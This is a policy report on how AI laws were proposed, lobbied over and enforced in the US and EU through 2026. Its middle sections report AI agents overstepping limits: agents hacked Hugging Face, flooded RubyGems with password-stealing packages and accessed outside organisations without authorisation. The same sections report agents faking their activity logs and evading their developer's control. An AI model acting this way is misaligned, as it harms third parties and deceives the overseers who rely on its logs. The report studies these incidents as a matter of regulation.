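| Deepfakes | 320 | 67 | About 21% |
| AI safety | 12 | 2 | About 17% |
| Broad laws like Colorado's | 33 | 0 | 0% |

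The percentages are rough, because MultiState counted the bills before it had a final total for the year, and one more safety law would have raised the pass rate for safety bills to 25%. Still, safety bills passed about as often as deepfake bills, so laws on catastrophic risk seem to be rare mainly because few legislators propose them. Theories about how legislators vote cannot explain why they propose so few, but theories about victims and ready legal tools might, since both affect which bills people think of drafting.

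Like SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, Colorado's original law required companies to prevent harm, whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to publish plans and report incidents. The first three all failed or lost their strictest provisions, although Colorado's concerned a present harm and the other two concerned catastrophes. In these cases, therefore, how much a law required of businesses predicted its fate better than whether the harm had already happened. Laws on sexual deepfakes can also be strict, but mostly toward people who make or share the images, rather than toward businesses that governors want to attract.

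### Which committee gets the bill

Committees decide which bills reach a vote, and their responsibilities could influence which risks they take seriously. In the European Parliament, the committees on consumer protection and civil liberties led the work on the AI Act, with help from those on legal affairs, industry and culture. None of these committees specialises in weapons or defence.

A committee's title doesn't determine which risks it focuses on. In California, the Assembly committee on privacy and consumer protection was the one that wanted stricter rules on catastrophic risk in both SB 1047 and SB 53.

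In Congress, committee jurisdiction has had a more visible effect. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It covered subjects ranging from research funding and teacher training to safety rules for the largest models, so a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the two representatives split the draft into 11 bills, each written for the committee that handles its subject.

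Over the summer, the Science Committee approved the bills sent to it. The FRONTIER Act, which contains the rules on catastrophic risk, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and by mid-September Obernolte was still hoping for a hearing in November. Splitting the draft let the less controversial parts advance and delayed the safety rules without anyone having to vote against them. The delay could have been temporary, since Obernolte also suggested recombining the pieces for a vote in December, but by then the revised FRONTIER Act had no Republican lead sponsor.

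### Preemption

Preemption can remove state laws on catastrophic risk while leaving those on present harms in place. The first title of the Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. The title would have left in place state rules on how people use AI, along with general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

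Frontier laws regulate development, so they fall on the preempted side of that division. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalise the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would also have displaced California's rules on disclosing training data and parts of its law on AI watermarks, so its effects were not limited to catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act's rules were meant to replace the state ones. If Congress passed preemption without them, developers would be subject to neither set of rules.

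The ten-year moratorium that Congress considered in 2025 was much broader and would have blocked most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Its breadth probably helped defeat it, because it gave people who cared about child safety, deepfakes or consumer rights a common reason to object.

In December 2025, President Trump avoided some of that opposition by ordering officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but not lawful state protections for children. The order made no similar exception for laws on catastrophic risk. A state legislator with time for one AI bill therefore had a reason to write it about chatbots and children instead of frontier models.

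The shift towards chatbot laws in 2026 partly fits this explanation, although California and New York had passed their chatbot laws before the order. Federal pressure also did not stop New York and Illinois from completing their frontier laws.

### The incidents and warnings of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, another technology company. Then, in September, an Anthropic researcher resigned and wrote that AI could kill everyone within a decade, and several industry leaders called for slower development. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes the bills that members of Congress proposed over the same months. Together with Saxena's account, it gives this order of events:

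- **4 June:** Obernolte and Trahan release their draft, with safety rules for the largest models.
- **23 July:** House members introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.
- **3 September:** Sanders and Casar announce their ban on superintelligence.
- **9 September:** Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announce the Stop Rogue AI Act.
- **12 September:** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publishes an essay urging a slower pace, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agree.
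- **16 September:** 107 House Democrats ask the Speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards.

The dates rule out some possible causes of these bills. Amodei's essay cannot have prompted bills that members had already announced. The safety rules behind the FRONTIER Act were in the June draft, which probably predates the Hugging Face breach. The Senate talks between Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz revived a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had introduced in 2023.

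The link to the breach is clearest for the Stop Rogue AI Act, because Gottheimer and Lawler cited it. But their bill is one of the mildest. It would ask a federal standards institute to develop ways to discover and control AI agents. The breach may have made other members more willing to support existing bills, but we can't tell from the timing alone. The approaching November congressional elections also gave members a reason to announce popular proposals.

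Representative Sam Liccardo, one of the Democrats who signed the letter to the Speaker, argued that Congress was repeating its mistake with social media by waiting for documented harm. The breach provided some evidence of harm, but it damaged a company's systems and didn't kill or injure anyone. Lawmakers' response therefore gives some support to the theory that they need evidence before they act, and less to the theory that they need victims voters can identify with.

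A dramatic incident was neither necessary nor sufficient for legislation. The EU agreed on its systemic-risk rules in 2023, and California passed SB 53 in 2025, without an incident comparable to the Hugging Face breach. In Congress, none of several finished bills had become law by early December, despite the breach and the industry's warnings. The Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that AI legislation couldn't be rushed, and Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".

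## How privacy, misinformation and catastrophic-risk rules have been enforced

While Congress debated new bills, state and European officials had to use existing laws to respond to the Hugging Face breach. California had SB 53, but its attorney general sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, two claims much older than AI. That choice partly supports the theory that present harms come first because the legal tools for them already exist. If the theory is right, authorities should have enforced privacy rules against AI companies early and easily, and rules on catastrophic risk late or not at all. They should have had less success with misinformation rules than with privacy rules, because harm from a false claim is harder to trace.

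### How privacy law reached ChatGPT

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016 and has applied it since May 2018. It doesn't mention AI, but it covers almost any company that handles information about identifiable people in the EU. Several of its rules matter for a chatbot:

- The company needs a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent or a legitimate interest that people's rights do not outweigh. This includes data it copied from public websites to train a model.
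- It must tell people what it does with their data.
- It must keep personal data accurate, and correct or erase errors.
- It must report most data breaches to the authorities within 72 hours.

National authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They can also order it to stop using the data, and Italy's authority, the Garante, did this to OpenAI four months after ChatGPT's release:

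1. On 20 March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and some payment details.
2. On 30 March, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not informed people properly, had no apparent legal basis for training on their data, produced false statements about them and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy.
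3. On 11 April, the Garante set its conditions for ChatGPT's return. OpenAI had to publish a clear notice, let people object to the use of their data for training, offer a way to correct or erase false statements, and add an age check. It also had to base its training on consent or legitimate interest, not on a contract with users.
4. On 28 April, OpenAI restored the service after making changes.
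5. In December 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed.
6. In March 2026, a court in Rome annulled the fine.

The order to stop worked much better than the fine. It led to changes in ChatGPT within a month, and the Garante did not have to prove that ChatGPT had harmed anyone. The Garante used the same power against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. This is the strongest evidence for the theory of ready legal tools, since a law written years before ChatGPT existed let the Garante take it offline throughout Italy.

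The GDPR's accuracy rule also covers some misinformation. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) describe a Norwegian man who asked ChatGPT about himself and was falsely told that he had murdered his children. The rule covers this story because it is inaccurate data about an identifiable person, but it wouldn't cover a false claim about a vaccine. Li and colleagues add that pressing companies for accuracy can backfire, since users may stop checking a chatbot that is usually right.

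The Garante's main objection to ChatGPT's training would have been hard to raise under California's privacy law, because that law exempts publicly available information, which covers much of the web text that developers train on. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 does let residents see, delete and correct the data a business holds about them, and refuse its sale. A 2024 amendment confirmed that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it. From January 2027, businesses that use software to make significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, must also notify people and often let them opt out.

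### Platforms, labels and sexual deepfakes

The EU's main law on harmful online content is the Digital Services Act of 2022. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess every year how their services might spread illegal content or harm elections, public health or children. They must then reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. (The Act calls these dangers "systemic risks" too, but they are risks from platforms and have nothing to do with a model's capabilities.)

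The Digital Services Act doesn't make false statements illegal, so enforcement tends to focus on how a platform is run. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X. It fined X for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data, none of which required it to decide whether a post was true.

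Regulators responded faster to sexual deepfakes. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into X over manipulated sexual images connected with its chatbot Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation the same month and within days sent a letter demanding that xAI, Grok's developer, stop the creation and distribution of such images, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). He relied on the state's existing criminal and civil law.

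The AI Act's own rule on deception, Article 50, took effect on 2 August 2026. Chatbots must identify themselves as automated, deepfakes need a label, and AI-made content must carry marks that software can detect. The Omnibus gave generators already on the market a few more months to add the marks. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, the same as for failing to mitigate systemic risk. An inspector can prove a violation by showing that a label is missing, without showing that the content fooled anyone. Help Net Security reports that more than 180 organisations had signed a voluntary compliance code by the time enforcement began.

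In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish sexual images of someone without consent, including deepfakes. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, enforces this removal requirement. Its task is fairly simple because the victim starts the process, and the image and the time of the request are the evidence.

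### Election deepfakes and the First Amendment

More than half of US states have laws on deepfakes in elections, and courts have ruled decisively against some of them. The First Amendment protects much false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals. A state that restricts political speech because of its content must generally show that the restriction serves a compelling interest and goes no further than necessary.

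A federal judge struck down two such California laws in the same set of lawsuits. One plaintiff, Christopher Kohls, had made a parody campaign advertisement in which a synthetic voice imitated Kamala Harris. The first law, AB 2839, let people sue over materially deceptive election content. The judge blocked most of it in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025, largely because it covered satire and ordinary political argument, and because the state had less restrictive options, such as answering false speech with true speech. The second, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label such content. The judge struck it down because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

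A federal judge in Hawaii struck down a similar election law in January 2026. Minnesota's law survived an early challenge from Kohls and a state legislator, but on procedural grounds, without a decision on the main constitutional question.

These rulings count against the view that lawmakers chose misinformation because it was easy to regulate. US legislators working on election deepfakes can point to a recent harm, identifiable victims and public sympathy, but their laws still run into a constitutional limit that safety-testing requirements for frontier models have not yet faced in court. The theory of ready legal tools explains this better if it also takes legal obstacles into account. It then correctly predicts that laws on sexual deepfakes, which depend on consent, fare better than laws on election deepfakes, which depend on falsity.

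### The first complaint under SB 53

California has been able to enforce SB 53 since 1 January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's systemic-risk duties since 2 August. By early December neither had announced a fine under these rules.

The first public accusation of violating SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that under the framework, this rating required special safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

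OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently over long periods, and that this model couldn't. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy, so it had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A case would probably have depended on the meaning of a sentence OpenAI wrote and on tests it chose.

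### The Hugging Face breach in California

The breach of July 2026 was a much more serious test of the rules. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and the agents tried to steal the answers. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 of them found a hidden message board, 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and some faked parts of their activity logs. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

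In the state's view, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold". The breach injured nobody and did no catastrophic damage, so only the law's provision on models that deceive their developer could apply. Falsified logs seem to fit that provision, but LawAI, a legal research group, points out that the deception must also occur outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The first condition was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing for hacking skill and not for honesty, but whether the second was met is a matter of opinion.

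It was also unclear whether the law covered the internal model most responsible for the breach. LawAI notes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that public data do not confirm whether that model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, said the governor should have accepted the original bill.

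State attorneys general turned to older laws. In August, a group of them wrote to OpenAI's chief executive that the company might have violated "consumer protection and data-privacy statutes" (City & State PA, 2026). California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation that month and served a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November.

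The suit makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models and let agents enter other organisations' systems. Under public nuisance law, it alleges that the testing endangers a considerable number of people and that this danger outweighs the testing's social value. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These were incidents the company itself reported, not 80 cyberattacks.

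OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and pointed to the technical reports and new safeguards OpenAI had published since July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

The older laws carry smaller penalties than SB 53. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, so it would have to prove 200 violations to collect $1 million, the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But under the older laws a judge can also order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up profits, and SB 53 contains no express power of that kind. Florida's attorney general has gone further and asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees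 it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

So existing law can apply to a loss of control, at least once AI agents have broken into someone else's computers. That weakens the idea that officials neglect catastrophic risk because they lack legal tools. Present harms still lead to more lawsuits. According to the Associated Press, at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, including children, and over dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide.

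### The AI Office's first requests

In Europe, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks of gaining its new powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August, which is less likely because that was a Saturday.

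Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of highly advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, and covered how they complied with copyright law. The Commission did not name the recipients of the safety requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, later disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Those requests concerned the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

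LawAI reports that OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, although it is doubtful that the AI Act required this. The only part of the Act's definition of a serious incident that might fit is "serious harm to property", and lawyers tend to read "property" as physical objects. The Commission's guidelines define serious incidents more broadly to include serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind companies or courts.

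The breach also raised the unsettled question of whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI said it never intended to release the internal model that caused most of the damage, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol were also involved, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, during the incident. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act, and that a useful report then had to cover the internal model too. If all the models involved had been unreleased, the AI Office might have had no right to a report.

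OpenAI did not report an earlier incident, in May, in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords. Companies can apparently interpret the same reporting duty differently from one month to the next.

Four months without a fine is weak evidence of the Commission's priorities. France's authority imposed the first very large GDPR fine, €50 million against Google, in January 2019, eight months after the regulation began to apply.

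### What an enforcer has to prove

| Rule | What the enforcer must show | What the evidence usually is |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Use of personal data without a legal basis, proper notice or accuracy | The company's data and notices |
| Digital Services Act | Failure to assess or reduce a risk, or to meet a transparency duty | Risk reports, audits, the platform's design |
| Article 50 of the AI Act | A missing label or mark | The content itself |
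| TAKE IT DOWN Act, for platforms | A valid request and no removal within 48 hours | The image and the time of the request |
| Article 55 of the AI Act | Inadequate evaluation, mitigation, reporting or security | Test results, model reports, the model |
| SB 53 | A missing or false document, a broken framework or an unreported incident | The company's own documents |

None of these rules requires proof that a disaster happened, and for catastrophic risk such a requirement would not be sensible. A regulator could not enforce a ban on causing a pandemic until people were dying. A ban on creating an unreasonable chance of one could apply earlier, but the state would have to prove a probability that nobody knows how to measure. Legislators therefore require companies to run specified tests, record the results, follow their own plans and report what goes wrong. These tasks leave a record, so a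 regulator can check whether a company did them without knowing how likely a pandemic was.

Privacy law also involves plenty of paperwork, but an inspector can check it against something observable. For example, the inspector can check the training data if a company states in a notice that it does not train on users' conversations. When a company concludes in a safety report that a model gives a novice no real help with a pathogen, the inspector can only repeat the test or look for a better one.

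*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a response to this lack of evidence. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and gives government some ways to check. The approach depends on those checks, but an incident report under SB 53 needs little more than a date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description, and LawAI finds nothing in the law that lets the emergency office demand a technical investigation or a follow-up. A company can also reveal less about the risks of its internal models by assessing them less thoroughly.

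CalMatters (2025) reports that some critics find SB 53 too narrow because its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out disinformation, discrimination and environmental damage. This is the opposite of the complaint that lawmakers care only about present harms.

Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 directs state agencies to recommend a new definition of a reportable incident that would cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face. LawAI proposes making theft of an unreleased model's parameters, evasion of controls and autonomous cyberattacks reportable as soon as they occur, whether or not anyone is hurt, and giving the emergency office power to compel records and testimony. Nobody outside government yet knows how many reports have been made under the present definition. The emergency office's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report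 Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

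## What lobbying records show about company influence

Critics accuse AI companies of talking about extinction to distract from the harms their products already cause, but also of keeping binding rules on catastrophic risk out of the law. If the first accusation is true, lobbying records should show companies pressing for laws on catastrophic risk while opposing laws on present harms. If the second is true, the records should show them opposing both.

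Lobbying papers, meeting logs and campaign finance filings can partly test claims about company influence. They show who asked for what, and successive drafts of a law show whether its text then changed to match. They rarely show why a legislator agreed, because the legislator may have already held the same view or heard it from someone else. US federal lobbying reports reveal even less, since they list the amounts spent and the bills lobbied on but not which side a company took.

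### What OpenAI asked the EU for

OpenAI's early lobbying on the AI Act is unusually well documented, because the European Commission had to release its records under freedom of information rules. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, describes a meeting in June 2022 and a seven-page paper that OpenAI sent to officials that September. The company made these requests:

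- General-purpose systems such as GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, should not count as high-risk by default.
- Legislators should drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. OpenAI thought labels would be enough.
- Some uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions, should be exempt from the high-risk rules.
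- Providers should be able to make safety updates quickly, without a lengthy assessment first.

The version that Parliament adopted in June 2023 left out the amendment, which OpenAI had opposed, and legislators added an exemption close to the one OpenAI wanted for hiring and education. But Google and Microsoft had also lobbied to keep the strictest duties off general-purpose systems, so nobody can tell how much OpenAI's paper contributed.

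These requests mostly concerned present harms, such as deception and unfair hiring. In May 2023, while the Act was still being negotiated, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems. A critic could reasonably say that OpenAI welcomed strict rules for future systems but sought lighter ones for the products it was selling.

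Still, the paper is weak evidence of a plan to distract anyone. Its main argument was that OpenAI's existing safeguards were good enough, and OpenAI sent it before ChatGPT's release and the public debate about extinction that followed. Altman also said in 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the threat.

### Lobbying on general-purpose models

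After Parliament's vote, the largest companies focused their lobbying on the rules for foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) draws on position papers that the Swedish government released. Google wanted the rules to cover only the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts and exempt models that were not on the market. Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of provisions.

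In the same papers, the companies also opposed rules on present harms. Google and Microsoft wanted to limit a transparency duty to deepfakes or to images, audio and video, which would have exempted text from chatbots. Google, Microsoft and Meta also objected to disclosing copyrighted training material. The companies resisted costly duties related to both catastrophic risks and present harms, which does not fit a strategy of promoting catastrophe rules or of resisting only those rules.

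The final Act is close to what Microsoft requested on both points. It doesn't require outside evaluators, and it doesn't cover research done before a model is released. Others wanted similar things here too. The US government had suggested that experts need only be "sufficiently" independent, and governments on the Council had their own reasons to avoid burdening research.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, up to the autumn. Of these, 84 were with companies or trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. These counts are good evidence of unequal access but weaker evidence of influence, because a meeting log doesn't record whether anyone changed their mind.

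The link between a company's request and a government's position is clearer for two European start-ups, Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. In its lobbying papers, the company argued that the law should regulate applications and not models, which became the German government's position. Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had called for more AI regulation while in office in 2022. By 2023 he owned shares in Mistral and was helping to organise an open letter from 150 European companies against the Act.

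*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) reports that President Macron openly lobbied for exemptions for open-model developers such as Mistral. They got only a partial exemption, but Mistral's chief executive called the final Act "perfectly manageable".

Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the companies had captured the process, partly because only GPT-4 exceeded the compute threshold at the time. That objection is weaker now because many other models have since passed the threshold. The companies also failed in their lobbying to keep binding duties on the largest models out of the Act.

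Companies continued to lobby over the code of practice. In early 2025, Meta criticized the second draft as "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Meta later publicly refused to sign the finished code, consistent with its private criticism.

### The letters on SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is a better test of the distraction claim because it dealt only with catastrophic risk. OpenAI opposed the bill, although a company that wanted lawmakers to concentrate on catastrophe should have supported it. In an August 2024 letter to Senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models.

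Anthropic's position on the bill changed as legislators amended it. In July 2024 it offered support only if they dropped the proposed state division for frontier models and most enforcement before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes it wanted, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill the month after Amodei's letter.

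The SB 1047 letters support the claim that OpenAI obstructed regulation. The evidence on Anthropic is more mixed, because the company helped weaken the bill and then gave it qualified support.

### The laws that companies supported

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before any other large AI company, according to KQED. It said that leading developers already published safety policies and test results, and that the bill would hold all covered developers to that standard. It warned that without a law, competition could tempt companies to cut back. A law like this places little burden on Anthropic and binds its rivals, but the warning could still be true.

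In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's SB 315, which includes the yearly outside audit that California had dropped. WTOP reports that TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards. The House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators voted against it.

OpenAI also supported California's two auditor laws of September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, another trade group, opposed them because they would make AI rules differ more between jurisdictions. At the time, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements, although it signed Trump's voluntary accord the same month.

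The companies may have offered this support because the duties had become lighter, because they feared a different law in every state, or because they had come to see the risk as greater.

The first reason has the most evidence in OpenAI's case. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which could have kept a model off the market, and supported SB 315, which requires checks on whether a company follows its own plan. It then opposed a Massachusetts proposal for independent evaluations of catastrophic risk every four months, and asked Massachusetts legislators to consider Illinois's yearly audit instead. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Google also opposed the proposal, while Anthropic supported it.

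Fear of differing state laws also influenced OpenAI's lobbying. An OpenAI representative told Illinois senators that aligned laws in Illinois, California and New York could in effect set a national direction, and the company's letters to Massachusetts warned against "fragmented oversight". But this fear can't fully explain OpenAI's positions, because it supported the auditor laws that the Business Software Alliance thought would fragment regulation.

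A changed view of the risk explains Anthropic's position better than OpenAI's. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone was no longer enough given the pace of progress, and it later supported the Massachusetts proposal. The dates count against this explanation for OpenAI, which supported SB 315 before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July and objected to Massachusetts's stricter evaluations in August.

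### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a framework for a federal law (Anthropic, 2026). The law would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the state threshold, and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic named four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. It argued that Congress should override state laws only if the federal law was at least as strong as the framework.

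OpenAI had published its own federal proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a research organisation, found that the proposal described preemption in much more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors it would depend on.

In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes how the government could halt a model:

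1. An outside evaluator, registered with the Commerce Department and paid by the developer, finds an imminent risk and reports it within 72 hours.
2. The department determines that the model poses a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.
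3. The department asks a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. It cannot do so itself, and no other federal agency may halt the model independently.

A model that helped someone make a nerve agent would apparently not qualify, no matter how many people were in danger, because the list does not include chemical weapons.

The table compares the draft with Anthropic's framework and with the version of the FRONTIER Act that House members introduced in July.

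| | Anthropic's framework, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft bill, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could halt a model | An agency, directly or through a court | Commerce Secretary, for limited periods | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Outside evaluators | Licensing is an option | Licensed | Registered |
| State frontier laws | Override only with an equally strong federal law | Override | Override rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

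Many safety advocates were angry about the draft, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects their reactions. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the draft would leave people less protected than they are under existing law. He read it as stopping states from suspending a dangerous model and requiring the federal judge to consider the harm to the developer. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, argued that the draft was weaker than Anthropic's own framework and so failed the company's test for preemption.

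Charlie Bullock of LawAI was less critical, calling the draft "pretty reasonable." He preferred its rules on auditors' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act, but thought its emergency powers were weaker. He also pointed out that a company might want a judge involved if it feared that officials would misuse a power to shut models down. Anthropic had some reason to fear this, because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

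Anthropic told Reuters that the draft reflected its June framework and would let the government block or deter dangerous deployments. Although Anthropic publicly warns about catastrophe, its draft asked Congress for a narrower power to stop a model than a pending bill offered. This could reflect a sincere worry about abuse of power, a wish for a weaker regulator, or both.

### Election spending in 2026

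Two networks of political action committees, which raise money to influence elections, fought over AI regulation in the 2026 midterms. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their final figures.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic |
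| Position | Light federal rules in place of state laws | Stricter rules, and no freeze on state laws without adequate federal safeguards |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

In February, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a non-profit in the second network. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later reported that the group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

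The largest contest was Bores's Democratic primary for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and he lost even though Public First spent almost twice as much, $15 million, supporting him. Leading the Future's high success rate is a poor measure of its power, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and had little record on AI.

OpenAI supported SB 315, an Illinois bill modelled partly on the RAISE Act, while the company's president, Greg Brockman, was funding a campaign against the RAISE Act's author. This makes OpenAI's support for the bill look less straightforward. However, Brockman's donations were personal, and he dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected.

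Leading the Future's message is nearly the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts. According to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s*, the group says it supports rules to protect children and privacy, while its affiliated non-profit urges Congress to override state AI laws. A politician who accepted both positions could pass popular rules on present harms while removing the states' frontier laws.

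Money of this kind may affect what Congress blocks more than what it passes. Most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate, so a network needs far fewer allies to block a strict law than to pass one.

### Funders concerned with existential risk

Advocacy groups, as well as companies, influence these laws. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a group worried about extinction from AI, co-sponsored SB 1047, and the Secure AI Project helped shape SB 315. CSIS notes that many of the same civil society organisations worked on both the EU's code of practice and the US state bills, and that some shared philanthropic funders. Few legislators propose laws on catastrophic risk, so a small number of groups with ready proposals can have a large effect on which laws exist.

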